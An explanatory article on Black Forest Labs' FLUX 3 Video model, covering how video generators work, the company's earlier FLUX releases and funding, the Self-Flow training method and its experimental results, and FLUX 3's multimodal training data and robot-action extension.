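# FLUX 3 Video: Black Forest Labs' video generation model

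## Video generation models and Black Forest Labs before FLUX 3

FLUX 3 Video is a video generation model from Black Forest Labs, an AI company with teams in Freiburg, Germany, and San Francisco. The company announced it on 23 July 2026 and opened it to general use on 4 August 2026. According to the company's release post, *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026), the model turns a written description, images or a few seconds of existing footage into clips of up to 20 seconds with sound, at 720p (HD) or, after upscaling, 1080p (Full HD). VentureBeat reported in *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3 capable of generating images* that it was the company's first public video model. Earlier FLUX releases had all made or edited still images.

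### How a video generator works

A digital video is a long list of numbers. A 720p frame has 1,280 by 720 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers. A 20-second video at 24 frames per second has 480 frames, or about 1.3 billion numbers. Most of these numbers are redundant, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are largely the same.

Most current generators therefore begin with an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns that grid back into a video. Engineers train the halves together by comparing the output with the original, so the grid holds the content that matters to a viewer, while the decoder fills in plausible fine texture. A typical video autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and merges every four frames into one.

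The next step cuts the compressed grid into tokens, the small units that the main network processes. If each token covers a two-by-two patch of the grid, one 720p image becomes 3,600 tokens and the 20-second clip becomes 432,000. These are round, illustrative figures, not the specifications of any FLUX model, but the 120-fold difference between them explains much of what follows.

The main network is a transformer, the same type of network that underlies chatbots. Its central operation, attention, compares every token with every other and updates each one using the others, so a patch that shows a hand in the first second can influence a patch in the tenth. Generation starts with a grid of random numbers of the right size. The transformer predicts how to change those numbers to make them more like a compressed real video, the program makes a small change in that direction, and the cycle repeats,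 often several dozen times. Early rounds determine the layout and broad movement, and later rounds add detail. The decoder then turns the finished tokens into frames.

Engineers train a transformer to do this by adding known amounts of noise to real videos and having the network remove the noise. The older name for this approach is diffusion. The FLUX models use flow matching, which includes diffusion as a special case (Black Forest Labs, 2024).

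A separate language network converts the text prompt into tokens, and the transformer attends to these alongside the picture. The language network can be large. According to TestingCatalog's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.2 image models*, the one in FLUX.2, the company's November 2025 image model, is a vision-language model (one that handles pictures as well as text) with 24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

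With attention to the prompt alone, the output usually follows the words only loosely. Many generators therefore make two predictions in every round, one with the prompt and one without it, and push the result further in the direction of the one with the prompt. A harder push gives a closer match to the prompt but less variety. Making two predictions also doubles the computation, so developers often train a second model to reach the guided result with one prediction per round. Black Forest Labs did this for one version of its first image model and described that version as "guidance-distilled".

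### Why video is harder than still images

In the example above, the clip has 120 times as many tokens as the single image. Attention compares every token with every other, so each round requires 120², or 14,400, times as many comparisons. Developers reduce this number by compressing the video more or by letting tokens attend to only part of the clip, but either method can reduce quality. Training also requires these comparisons. FLUX 3 was trained on images, video and audio together, and video prediction took over 95% of the computation, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026).

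Keeping a video consistent over time is a separate difficulty. A face has to remain the same face when the head turns, and a cup that passes behind a jug has to come out the other side with its handle where it was. Even if each of the 480 frames looks fine by itself, the clip may flicker or a character's jacket may slowly change colour. Movement also has to look plausible, since viewers notice at once when a foot slides over the floor or a heavy box rises as if it were empty. Consistency is harder to maintain across cuts, because few pixels carry over after a change of camera angle and the model has to rebuild the same person and room from a new side. VentureBeat considered poor continuity across shots, rather than the quality of single clips, the reason generated video had stayed out of most commercial production.

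Audio makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video with sound, by Black Forest Labs' count, which would be about 2,000 in the example. It is hard to generate because it has to match the timing of the picture. Lips close for a "b" or a "p" for roughly a tenth of a second, or two or three frames, and a door looks wrong if the slam is heard slightly before it shuts. Early video generators avoided the problem by making silent clips, to which users added sound with another tool. Such a tool can fit a bang to an explosion, but it cannot change the lips to suit a line of dialogue because the picture is already finished. With native audio, the model generates sound and picture together, so each can adjust to the other in every round. Black Forest Labs considers audio the easy part once a model has learned video, reasoning that the sound of an impact follows from the impact.

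### From latent diffusion to FLUX.1

Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser, who founded Black Forest Labs in 2024, had helped make this design standard. As researchers at LMU Munich, they worked on latent diffusion, which they published in 2022. Latent diffusion ran every round of noise removal on the autoencoder's compressed grid, whereas many earlier diffusion models used full-size pixels. This reduced computation enough for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, to run on a home graphics card.

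The three later worked at Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion. According to *Out of the Black Forest*, Rombach co-wrote the papers on Stable Diffusion's successor, Stable Diffusion XL, and on Stable Video Diffusion, so FLUX 3 was Black Forest Labs' first public video model but not its team's first. Stable Video Diffusion animated a still image into a silent clip of 14 or 25 frames. Stability AI lost many of its leading employees in April 2024, and several of them joined the new firm.

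Black Forest Labs launched on 1 August 2024 with $31 million in seed funding, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It released FLUX.1, an image model with 12 billion parameters, the same day in three versions. The company sold access to the strongest, Pro, through an API, which let other firms' software send requests to the model and receive results. Dev, distilled from Pro, had open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run the model for non-commercial purposes. Schnell (German for "fast") needed only a few rounds of noise removal and came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

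FLUX.1 reached a mass audience within weeks. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built it into the chatbot Grok for paying users of the social network X, and users posted large numbers of FLUX pictures there. Some, including one of Donald Trump posing with guns, were realistic enough to alarm the press. In December xAI replaced FLUX with its own model, Aurora, according to Wikipedia's *Flux (text-to-image model)*. By then the French company Mistral AI had put FLUX Pro into its chatbot, Le Chat.

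### The video model that took two years

Black Forest Labs ended its August 2024 launch post with a section headed "Up Next: SOTA Text-to-Video for All". It promised that FLUX.1 would be the foundation for a suite of text-to-video systems, with "precise creation and editing at high definition and unprecedented speed", but gave no date. In early 2026 Wikipedia still listed a text-to-video model named "SOTA" as under development, which looks like a misreading of the heading, where "SOTA" means "state of the art".

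FLUX 3 appeared nearly two years after the teaser and followed a different plan. Black Forest Labs trained it on images, video and audio from the beginning rather than extending an image model to video.

In the meantime the company stayed with still images. In October 2024 it released FLUX1.1 Pro, which generated images six times faster than FLUX.1 Pro, and opened its own API. In November it released a set of editing tools for filling in or extending parts of a picture and for guiding a new image with the outlines or depth of an existing one.

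FLUX.1 Kontext, released in May 2025, let users edit a photograph by describing the change in words. *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes Rombach calling it "the first model that was able to edit images and maintain character consistency". This is a founder's claim about his own product, but it shows that the company was working on keeping a person recognisable from one picture to the next. Video models have to do the same across the hundreds of frames in a clip. In September 2025, Adobe offered Kontext Pro in a test version of Photoshop, and Black Forest Labs collaborated with Meta on Vibes, an app for AI-generated video.

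Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 on 25 November 2025. It could use up to ten reference images at once, so a product or character from several photographs could reappear in a new scene. It could also edit images at up to four megapixels. Its Dev version had 32 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for FLUX.1. The company also released the FLUX.2 autoencoder separately under Apache 2.0, the only fully open-source part of the launch, according to *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models* (2025). The smaller Klein models followed in January 2026.

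The main releases before FLUX 3 reached users on these terms:

| Model | Released | Access |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Schnell | August 2024 | Open weights, commercial use allowed |
| FLUX.1 Dev | August 2024 | Open weights, non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.1 Pro and FLUX1.1 Pro | August and October 2024 | API only |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro and Max | May 2025 | API only |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Dev | June 2025 | Open weights, non-commercial licence |
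| FLUX.2 Pro and Flex | November 2025 | API only |
| FLUX.2 Dev | November 2025 | Open weights, non-commercial licence |
| FLUX.2 Max | December 2025 | API only |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 4 billion parameters | January 2026 | Open weights, commercial use allowed |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 9 billion parameters | January 2026 | Open weights, non-commercial licence |

### Business and funding

The pattern in the table is a sales strategy. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, called it "a potentially workable business model" two months after the launch. Hobbyists and researchers download the free versions, adapt them and show what they can do. A large company that wants to use a Dev model in its own products has to buy a licence, and customers who don't want to run a model themselves pay for the API. "Open source is just a very good way of extending a funnel,"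 Blattmann told Lazarus. Rombach said the split was roughly half usage-driven products and half enterprise licences, but the company declined to give revenue figures.

Investors put far more money into Black Forest Labs after its first year. On 1 December 2025 the company announced a $300 million Series B, a later-stage funding round, led by the investment firm AMP and Salesforce Ventures at a valuation of $3.25 billion. In the same press release, Black Forest Labs (2025) disclosed an earlier Series A led by Andreessen Horowitz and put its total funding at over $450 million, which implies that the Series A raised about $120 million. Several investors also use the models or sell the company its tools. Adobe, Canva and Deutsche Telekom have built FLUX into their products, and Nvidia makes the chips that such models commonly run on. VentureBeat reported the same valuation and total funding in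 July 2026.

The company remained small for a developer of large models. Rombach told G7 leaders in June 2026 that the lab had 90 people (*Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation*, 2026), and VentureBeat reported a team of 100 a month later. The film director Martin Scorsese became an adviser that June, and the Art Directors Guild and others in the creative professions protested. Black Forest Labs has never described its training data in detail. In an August 2026 interview, the founders denied using LAION, a large public collection of links to images on the web, but would not name the data they did use.

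### The market in mid-2026

FLUX 3 Video entered a field in which much larger companies already had products. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, makes Seedance, and Google makes Gemini Omni Flash. Kuaishou, which runs one of China's biggest short-video apps, makes Kling. The Chinese retail and cloud group Alibaba makes Happy Horse, and the Shanghai AI company MiniMax makes MiniMax H3. Grok Imagine Video comes from xAI, the former FLUX customer. The American specialists Runway and Luma also sell video models. VentureBeat reported in July that ByteDance had postponed the international release of Seedance 2.0 indefinitely, after Netflix, Disney and other studios threatened legal action over copyright. Clips were short across the field. Gemini Omni Flash had a limit of 10 seconds and Happy Horse 15, while OpenAI's Sora, which had reached 20, was no longer available. Sound had become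 standard, and the announcement *FLUX 3* (2026), which first compared the model with eight of these rivals, used clips with audio throughout.

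## March 2026: Self-Flow, the training method behind FLUX 3

Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 with a method called Self-Flow. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026) described the method in March, four months before the company announced the model. Its eight authors, who include company founders Esser and Rombach, tested Self-Flow on small models that generate images, short video clips or music. In July, Black Forest Labs wrote that FLUX 3 "builds on" Self-Flow. Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), who adapted FLUX 3 to factory robots, confirmed in November that it was the training method in *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation*.

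### Flow matching

Self-Flow extends flow matching, the method by which the earlier FLUX models learned to turn noise into pictures. Write x₀ for the tokens of a real image, video or sound, and x₁ for a set of random numbers of the same size. A number t between 0 and 1 sets how much noise the training program mixes in:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

At t = 0 the sample is clean and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t rises from 0 to 1, every number in the sample moves in a straight line from its data value to its noise value. Its velocity along the way is constant and equals x₁ − x₀. The network f receives the noisy sample, the value of t and usually a text prompt, and has to predict this velocity. Training reduces the average squared error of the prediction:

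L_gen = E ‖f(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

E stands for the average over the training data, the random noise and the values of t.

The network can't predict every velocity correctly, because many combinations of data and noise lead to the same xₜ. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average velocity over those combinations. Near t = 1, almost any picture could lie behind the noise, so the average points only towards a blurry mix of the possible pictures. The average becomes more specific as the noise falls, so generation takes many small steps. It starts from pure noise at t = 1, and each step subtracts a small multiple of the newly predicted velocity, until t = 0. This process solves the differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) backwards in time. Chefer and colleagues used 50 steps in most of their tests.

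Developers can also choose how often each value of t comes up in training. This choice, called the noise schedule, affects output quality, and the best schedule depends on the autoencoder and the type of data.

### Borrowed features

Each layer of a transformer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its features. In a good image model, the features in the middle layers represent what a patch shows, for example that it is part of a dog's ear. Flow matching does little to train the network to produce such features, because when every token has the same amount of noise, the network can often remove the noise from a patch using the neighboring patches, without identifying what the whole picture shows.

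Generators improve when their features improve. The usual way to improve those features is REPA (short for "representation alignment"), which Sihyun Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024. REPA uses features from a second network, usually Meta's image encoder DINOv2, which learned to group images by content and cannot generate them. During training, DINOv2 receives the clean image and the generator receives the noisy one. An extra loss term trains the generator to produce features that resemble DINOv2's. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its parameters never change, and the finished generator runs without it. The version of DINOv2 in common use has only 86 million parameters, yet it noticeably improves generators many times its size.

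To test whether better borrowed features help more, Chefer and colleagues replaced the usual encoder, DINOv2-B, with three stronger relatives (DINOv2-L, DINOv3-B and DINOv3-H+). The images became worse, and the strongest encoder produced the worst ones. SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures and text together, also did slightly worse than DINOv2 at text-to-image generation, where it should have had an advantage.

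They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which runs real and generated images through an image-recognition network and measures how much the resulting features differ in average and spread. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) does the same for whole clips with a video-recognition network, so it also registers unnatural movement. Lower scores are better for both.

On video, plain flow matching scored an FVD of 50.95. Adding Depth Anything 3, a model that estimates how far away things are, worsened the score to 51.52, and adding V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video, worsened it to 53.55. DINOv2 improved it to 49.59 even though it works on still images, but the individual frames were slightly worse than with plain flow matching. Chefer and colleagues suspect that relations over time are harder to learn than relations in space, so a mismatch between what the encoder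 and the generator are trained to do causes more harm in video. They didn't test this explanation separately.

With the music encoder MERT, REPA performed about the same as plain flow matching on audio generation. The main error measure was 148.883, against 148.874 for plain flow matching, and two other measures improved slightly. The Self-Flow paper's closing section overstates this result by saying that REPA degrades audio generation. On its project page, Black Forest Labs claims only that MERT provided "no benefit", which fits the numbers better.

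The video comparison also used REPA in its general form, because the researchers wanted one method for every type of data. Other groups have adapted REPA to video. *Looking Ahead* (2026), a paper on generating video in successive chunks, lists versions that align features across frames, or that align the relations between features to make movement more physically plausible. These might have done better than V-JEPA 2 did with the general form. The experiments show that a stronger encoder is not automatically a better teacher, but they don't rule out that some outside encoder, used in the right way, would help video a great deal.

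### How Self-Flow works

Self-Flow takes its target features from the generator itself. Two copies of the network take part. The "student" is the copy in training, and the "teacher" is a running average of the student's recent versions. The teacher gets an easier view of the same sample, and the student has to predict the teacher's features from a harder one. A training step goes like this:

1. The program draws two noise levels, t and s, from the noise schedule.
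2. It picks a random set of tokens, the mask. Masked tokens get noise level s and all others get t. The chance that a token falls into the mask is at most one half: 25% for images, 50% for audio and 10% for video in the main experiments.
3. The student receives this mixed sample, along with the noise level of each token, and predicts every token's velocity. The errors give the ordinary flow matching loss, L_gen.
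4. The teacher receives the same sample with all tokens at the lower of the two noise levels.
5. The program takes the student's features from about 30% of the way through its layers and the teacher's from about 70%. A small additional network converts the student's features, and the program measures how well the two match.
6. The program adjusts the student to reduce both errors. It then updates the teacher, which keeps 99.99% of its old parameter values and takes 0.01% from the student.

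The feature loss uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

L_rep = −E cos(student features, teacher features)

The complete loss is L = L_gen + γ·L_rep, with γ = 0.8. The minus sign means that a better match lowers the loss.

To see what each copy receives, suppose a sample has four tokens with one number each (the video tokens in the experiments have 48 numbers each). The program draws t = 0.8 and s = 0.3, and only token 2 is in the mask.

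| Token | Data x₀ | Noise x₁ | Student's noise level | Student's input | Teacher's input (level 0.3) | Target velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.1 | −3 |
| 2 (masked) | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

For token 1, the student's input is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4, and the teacher's is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. The target velocity is −1 − 2 = −3 at either noise level, because the path is straight. A student that predicted −3 exactly could recover the data value in one step, because −0.4 − 0.8 × (−3) = 2.

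"Masked" is a slightly misleading word here, because token 2 isn't hidden. It is the only token that the student receives at the same noise level as the teacher. To match the teacher's features for the other three tokens, the student should do best by using token 2 through attention, which requires some information about how the parts of the sample fit together. If the draw had been t = 0.3 and s = 0.8, token 2 would have been the only noisier token, with three cleaner neighbours to draw on. The two cases are equally likely.

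Chefer and colleagues first tried two more extreme kinds of uneven noise. One turned some tokens into pure noise. The other, known as diffusion forcing, gave every token its own noise level. Both produced considerably worse images than plain flow matching. They argue that this is because all tokens have the same amount of noise during generation, and a model rarely trained on such samples handles them badly. With only two noise levels, training samples stay closer to those the model processes during generation, and each token individually has the same distribution of noise levels as in ordinary training. Using two levels improved images slightly even without the teacher.

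SRA (Self-Representation Alignment), which Dengyang Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, had already used this kind of teacher. In SRA, a student matches the deeper features of a running-average teacher that receives a cleaner sample. All of the student's tokens have the same noise level, and Self-Flow added the mixture of two levels in one sample.

### Results for images, video and music

The main experiments compared models that had about 625 million parameters and used FLUX.2's transformer design. The image models trained on 20 million captioned images, the video models on 6 million clips and the audio models on one million ten-second pieces of music. Each video clip had 45 frames at a height of 192 pixels, or about 3,000 tokens, which is tiny by the standards of a commercial generator. For each type of data, all methods ran for the same number of training steps. The last column gives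 the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), the audio equivalent of FID.

| Training method | Image FID | Video FVD | FID of single video frames | Audio FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 4.08 | 50.95 | 9.28 | 148.87 |
| REPA with DINOv2 (MERT for audio) | 3.92 | 49.59 | 9.39 | 148.88 |
| SRA | 3.70 | 49.75 | 9.02 | 147.22 |
| Self-Flow | 3.61 | 47.81 | 8.92 | 145.65 |

Self-Flow had the lowest error in every column. Compared with plain flow matching, it reduced the error by about 12% for images, 6% for video and 2% for audio. SRA achieved about four fifths of the improvement for images, but less than two fifths of the improvement in FVD, so the mixture of noise levels seems to matter more for video than for images. The researchers also calculated the image distance using DINOv2's features instead of the usual network's. Self-Flow's distance was again lower than REPA's, at 167.98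 against 173.35, even though REPA trains the generator to imitate those same features.

In text-to-image training, Self-Flow reached the same quality as REPA about 2.8 times as fast, and it kept improving while REPA levelled off. The results were closer on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Self-Flow needed about three million training steps to overtake REPA there, and it finished with an FID of 5.70 against REPA's 5.89. Chefer and colleagues attribute Self-Flow's slow start to DINOv2's training data, which included ImageNet and many pictures chosen for their similarity to it.

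The scaling runs were probably the most important result for a company about to train a much larger model. The researchers trained text-to-image models with 290 million, 420 million, 625 million and 1 billion parameters. Self-Flow's lead over REPA grew with each increase in size, and its 625-million-parameter model beat REPA's 1-billion-parameter model. This supports the researchers' view that a fixed encoder becomes a bottleneck as the generator grows. However, they tested scaling only for images, and the largest model was still small.

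The differences in the table are modest. The table gives one number per method, without showing how much repeated runs would vary, and no people rated the results. In the audio experiments, the researchers tried every method with several noise schedules, but they also tried Self-Flow with four mask sizes, which gave it more chances to find a good setting. Still, it beat the alternatives across a wide range of settings. Self-Flow ranked first for images, video and music, which is better evidence for the method than any one of the gaps.

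### Training on several kinds of data at once

FLUX 3 learns from images, video and audio in one network, so Chefer and colleagues' mixed runs resemble its training more than the separate runs do. In the mixed runs, images, video and music each had their own input and output layers but shared the rest of the network. About 57% of the training batches contained images, 30% video and 13% audio. The researchers repeated the training with five different weightings of the three kinds of data in the loss.

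Self-Flow beat plain flow matching on all six quality measures under all five sets of weights. FVD fell by 4% to 9%, and the audio measures improved by 0.2% to 3%. The three kinds of data also competed heavily for capacity in the small network. Self-Flow's FVD was 112 with a video weight of 0.08 and 58 with a weight of 0.63.

An appendix to the paper covers generating video and sound together from a first frame, the task closest to FLUX 3 Video. Some models started from a network already trained on images, video and sound, and others from one trained only on video. After further training on the same number of videos, the models with the mixed start produced better video under both Self-Flow and plain flow matching, so training on images and sound evidently helped with video. Self-Flow with the video-only start still beat plain flow matching with the mixed start. The comparison used FVD, which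 measures only the picture, so it doesn't show whether the sound matched the action.

The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter mixed model with Self-Flow and published sample images from it next to samples from plain flow matching. The Self-Flow samples had more legible text, but the researchers gave no measurements for this model.

### The robot simulation

A model that predicts what happens next in a video might also predict what a robot should do. To test this, Chefer and colleagues took the mixed models with a high weight for video and trained them further on 73,500 recorded robot demonstrations from the RT-1 dataset. Each model generated 49 video frames and six robot movements together from an instruction and a picture of the scene. SIMPLER, a robot task simulator, then carried out the movements and returned a new picture, and the cycle repeated.

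After 30,000 training steps, the Self-Flow model had some success in all four groups of tasks, while the plain flow matching model failed every time it had to open a drawer and put an object inside. After 100,000 steps, the two models were about equal at picking up a drink can and at opening or closing a drawer. Self-Flow was still clearly ahead at moving one object next to another and at opening a drawer and putting an object inside.

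The researchers read this as a sign that Self-Flow's features support more complex visual reasoning. Each saved version of the model made only seven attempts at the two-stage task and ten at moving one object near another, then repeated the set once. The trials also didn't include REPA or SRA, so the advantage could come from feature alignment in general rather than from Self-Flow in particular.

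### Which parts matter, and what they cost

Chefer and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained on ImageNet. Removing the feature loss hurt quality most, raising FID by more than 4 points. Removing the mask raised it by more than 1 point. Limiting the second noise level to at most 0.2 below the first was almost as bad as removing the mask, so the contrast between cleaner and noisier tokens has to be large some of the time. When they replaced the cosine with a plain difference between features, training became unstable because the features kept growing. The choice of layers mattered little, as long as the teacher's features did not come from too early in the network or the student's from too late.

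The researchers name two drawbacks. One is that the teacher has to process every sample, which adds a forward pass (one run of the data through the network) to each training step. They don't report how much time this adds. As a rule of thumb, adjusting the parameters takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a step should take roughly a third more computation than in plain flow matching. That is small next to a 2.8-fold gain in speed, and REPA also has to run an encoder. The finished generator needs no extra computation to run, because it doesn't use the teacher.

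Self-Flow's other drawback is that it is sensitive to the noise schedule, which determines how different the two noise levels usually are. In one text-to-image test, a better schedule helped Self-Flow a lot and REPA only a little, so a developer who used a poor schedule would see much less of the benefit. The researchers found that the best schedule for plain flow matching also works well for Self-Flow, which makes it a sensible starting point.

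### Later tests of the explanation

Several groups examined Self-Flow over the following months. In *From SRA to Self-Flow*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) questioned why it works. Jiang had also led the work on SRA, the rival method, so had a stake in the answer. The team kept the two noise levels but blocked attention between tokens at different levels. If Self-Flow works because cleaner tokens provide clues about noisier ones, this should hurt performance.

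The block made little difference to image quality. After 800,000 steps on ImageNet, a small model had an FID of 25.06 with the block and 25.19 without it. Using two noise levels instead of one improved FID from 26.34 to 25.19. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the mixed noise works mainly as data augmentation, giving the model more varied versions of the same picture to learn from.

That result holds for a 25% mask, but with a 50% mask, the block raised FID from 24.39 to 38.19. The team attributes this to a mismatch between training and generation, where all tokens can attend to each other. Adding some ordinary samples to the training lowered FID to 24.15. The explanation is reasonable, and the experiment weakens the original account for images. It is unclear whether this applies to video, since a clip offers many more clues from one frame to the next.

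Jiang and colleagues also compared the methods with guidance, a technique that pushes a result closer to the prompt. Chefer and colleagues had turned it off for all their measurements to keep the comparison fair. With guidance, REPA beat Self-Flow on ImageNet, with an FID of 1.42 against 1.47, and 2.08 against 2.12 at a higher resolution. These gaps are tiny, and ImageNet is the dataset that suits REPA best. But many generators run with guidance, so Self-Flow's narrow ImageNet win without guidance is not a safe basis for ranking the two methods.

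Even a large improvement in features doesn't always produce better pictures, so the link between the two is also looser than the March paper suggests. A common test of features is to freeze the network and train a simple classifier on them to identify what a picture shows. *Representation by Design in Generation* (Wu, Wang and Wei, 2026) points out that Self-Flow improved the best result on this test by only about one percentage point over plain flow matching. Wu, Wang and Wei added a token that summarises the whole image and trained the student to match the teacher's summary of a differently noised copy. Classification accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.1%, but FID on ImageNet did not improve, going from 5.12 to 5.26. In text-to-image training, the same change did improve FID, lowering it from 2.52 to 2.37.

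Research on outside encoders has continued since Self-Flow appeared, when VentureBeat wrote of a potential end to the reliance on them. *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026), a September paper on another way to use outside features, lists several refinements to REPA, including versions that switch off the alignment early in training. Other researchers have applied Self-Flow in new areas. *FlowSep 2* (2026) describes a system that uses Self-Flow's feature loss to separate the sounds in a recording. It keeps ordinary, even noise for the flow matching loss and uses the mixed noise only for the feature loss.

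### From small models to FLUX 3

None of the March experiments involved a model like FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs later built a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on FLUX 3, about eleven times the size of the models in the main experiments. A 20-second HD clip also has more than a hundred times as many tokens as 45 small frames, according to the illustrative calculation in the previous section. Self-Flow's lead over REPA widened as the image models grew from 290 million to 1 billion parameters, but those runs didn't include larger models, where the lead could keep growing or shrink.

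To learn how much Self-Flow contributed to FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs would have to train a second model of the same size on the same data with plain flow matching, which would be very expensive. The July announcement has a chart comparing the two methods, but its measures (Fréchet distance for each kind of data and robot success over four groups of tasks) match those of the March paper, so it probably shows the small models again. Outsiders can check only part of the work, because Chefer and colleagues released the ImageNet model and the code to generate pictures with it, but no video model.

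The closest independent evidence at a larger scale comes from *Beyond Distribution Matching*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the Chinese company Tencent. They distilled two existing video models, training them to produce a clip in four steps instead of dozens. Models that use so few steps often flicker and blur fine detail. The team added a feature loss modelled on Self-Flow's, with two noise levels and a running-average teacher. This loss took up about 6% of the training time.

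The larger of the two, Tencent's HunyuanVideo-1.5, has 8.3 billion parameters. With the added loss, its score for steadiness between frames rose from 96.39 to 96.86 out of 100, and its score for consistency rose from 94.11 to 94.65, with the same amount of movement. In the published examples, scrambled lettering became legible. The gains are small but agree with the March results, in a model several times larger than any that Chefer and colleagues measured. Because distillation starts from a finished model, this doesn't test Self-Flow for training a model from scratch.

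Chen and colleagues also found a possible weakness in the mask. Chefer's team had argued that masking discourages a video model from copying content from one frame to the next. But their mask picks each token independently, so a noisy patch often has a clean version of itself in a neighbouring frame. In Chen's experiments, this kind of mask led to steadier backgrounds but less movement, which the team attributes to copying between frames. Using the same mask in every frame removed this opportunity to copy and produced clips with more movement. Chisari and colleagues mention that FLUX 3's training used a random mask, but not which kind.

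## July 2026: one model for video, sound, images and robot actions

Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3 on 23 July 2026 as a single model that generates images, video and sound and can predict a robot's movements. At the time, developers had to apply for early access to FLUX 3 Video, and the company planned to open each capability to everyone after feedback and safety testing.

VentureBeat reported that Black Forest Labs planned four product lines. FLUX 3 Video would make clips with sound, FLUX 3 Image would make and edit pictures, FLUX 3 Action would control robots, and FLUX 3 Dev would have open weights, like the Dev versions of FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. According to DataNorth's *Black Forest Labs releases FLUX 3* (2026), Action also entered early access on the day of the announcement, and Image was to follow within weeks. Black Forest Labs gave only "the next few weeks and months" as the timeframe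 for the whole plan.

All of these products come from one transformer. The Decoder reproduced a diagram that shows it with a separate encoder and decoder for each of images, video, audio and actions.

### Several records of one reality

Black Forest Labs built a single model because it sees images, video and sound as partial records of the same events. A photograph shows how things are arranged at one moment, and video adds movement. Sound can convey what the picture may not, such as whether a struck pipe is metal or plastic. A model that has to predict both the picture and the sound of a hammer hitting the pipe can reduce its errors on both by representing what the pipe is made of. In the company's words, "the sound has to match the impact, the motion has to obey the mass". It repeated the idea in August under the heading "Video Models Must be Reality Models".

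Some evidence from other models supports joint training. In the March experiments, small models trained first on images, video and sound later produced better video than those trained first on video alone. Nvidia reported a similar gain for Cosmos 3, its open model for robots and other machines. A robot controller made from the full multimodal version completed 36.8% of a set of simulated tasks, up from 28.1%.

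Neither result shows how much sound contributed, and Black Forest Labs hasn't published a comparison of FLUX 3 trained with and without it. Sound was a small part of the training, since video prediction took over 95% of the computation. The company's view that a model learns audio easily once it has learned video is a good reason to expect convincing sound from a video model, but a weaker reason to expect that training on sound improves the pictures.

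### What went into training

The fullest account of the training data is in a form that the European Union's AI Act requires, Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The form asks for broad size ranges:

| Kind of data | Amount | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Mostly captions for images and videos |
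| Images | More than 1 billion | Acquired, open and synthetic collections, plus images made to order |
| Video, including its sound | More than 1 million hours | Acquired, open and synthetic collections, plus videos made to order |
| Separate audio | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Sound effects, background noise and speech |

Black Forest Labs said in its post on the robot project that it trained FLUX 3 on "tens of millions of hours" of general video and hundreds of thousands of hours of footage of people and robots handling objects.

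According to the form, the company licensed images, video and audio from rights holders and obtained more text, images and video from other private suppliers under confidential agreements. It did not run its own web crawlers. It may also have used text and images from customers who used earlier FLUX models through the API and did not opt out. It generated some images and videos with its own models. The newest data dates from June 2026.

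Black Forest Labs names one outside dataset, Egocentric-100K, a public collection of first-person video from the company Build AI. The form requires developers to list every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, and the company entered "N/a". Taken literally, that means it used dozens of public collections for each kind of data. Artists and film studios can't tell from the form whether their work is in the training data, because the company doesn't name its private suppliers and, on the question about respecting opt-outs, refers only to those suppliers' own measures.

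Black Forest Labs has also not published the number of parameters in FLUX 3 or FLUX 3 Video, the total computation or the share of data from each source. VentureBeat noted that the July comparisons with rival models did not include the number of raters or samples. By contrast, Nvidia reports training Cosmos 3 on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples.

### Adding actions to the video model

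In its press release, Black Forest Labs (2026) listed action prediction among the kinds of data on which it jointly trained FLUX 3. The technical post describes action prediction as a later addition. An action is a short list of numbers, such as the positions of a robot's joints, so it takes up very little space compared with video. The company reasoned that if FLUX 3 already represents how objects move, learning to predict actions should disturb it only briefly.

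To test this, Black Forest Labs added action prediction during a large training run and had people rate the model's videos as training went on. The ratings for videos generated from text and from images fell by up to 10%. After 3,500 training steps, they had returned to their earlier level, and the model could also predict actions.

The result is evidence that one network can do both jobs. In the small models from March, the different kinds of data competed heavily for capacity, but FLUX 3 evidently had room for at least as much action data as the company added.

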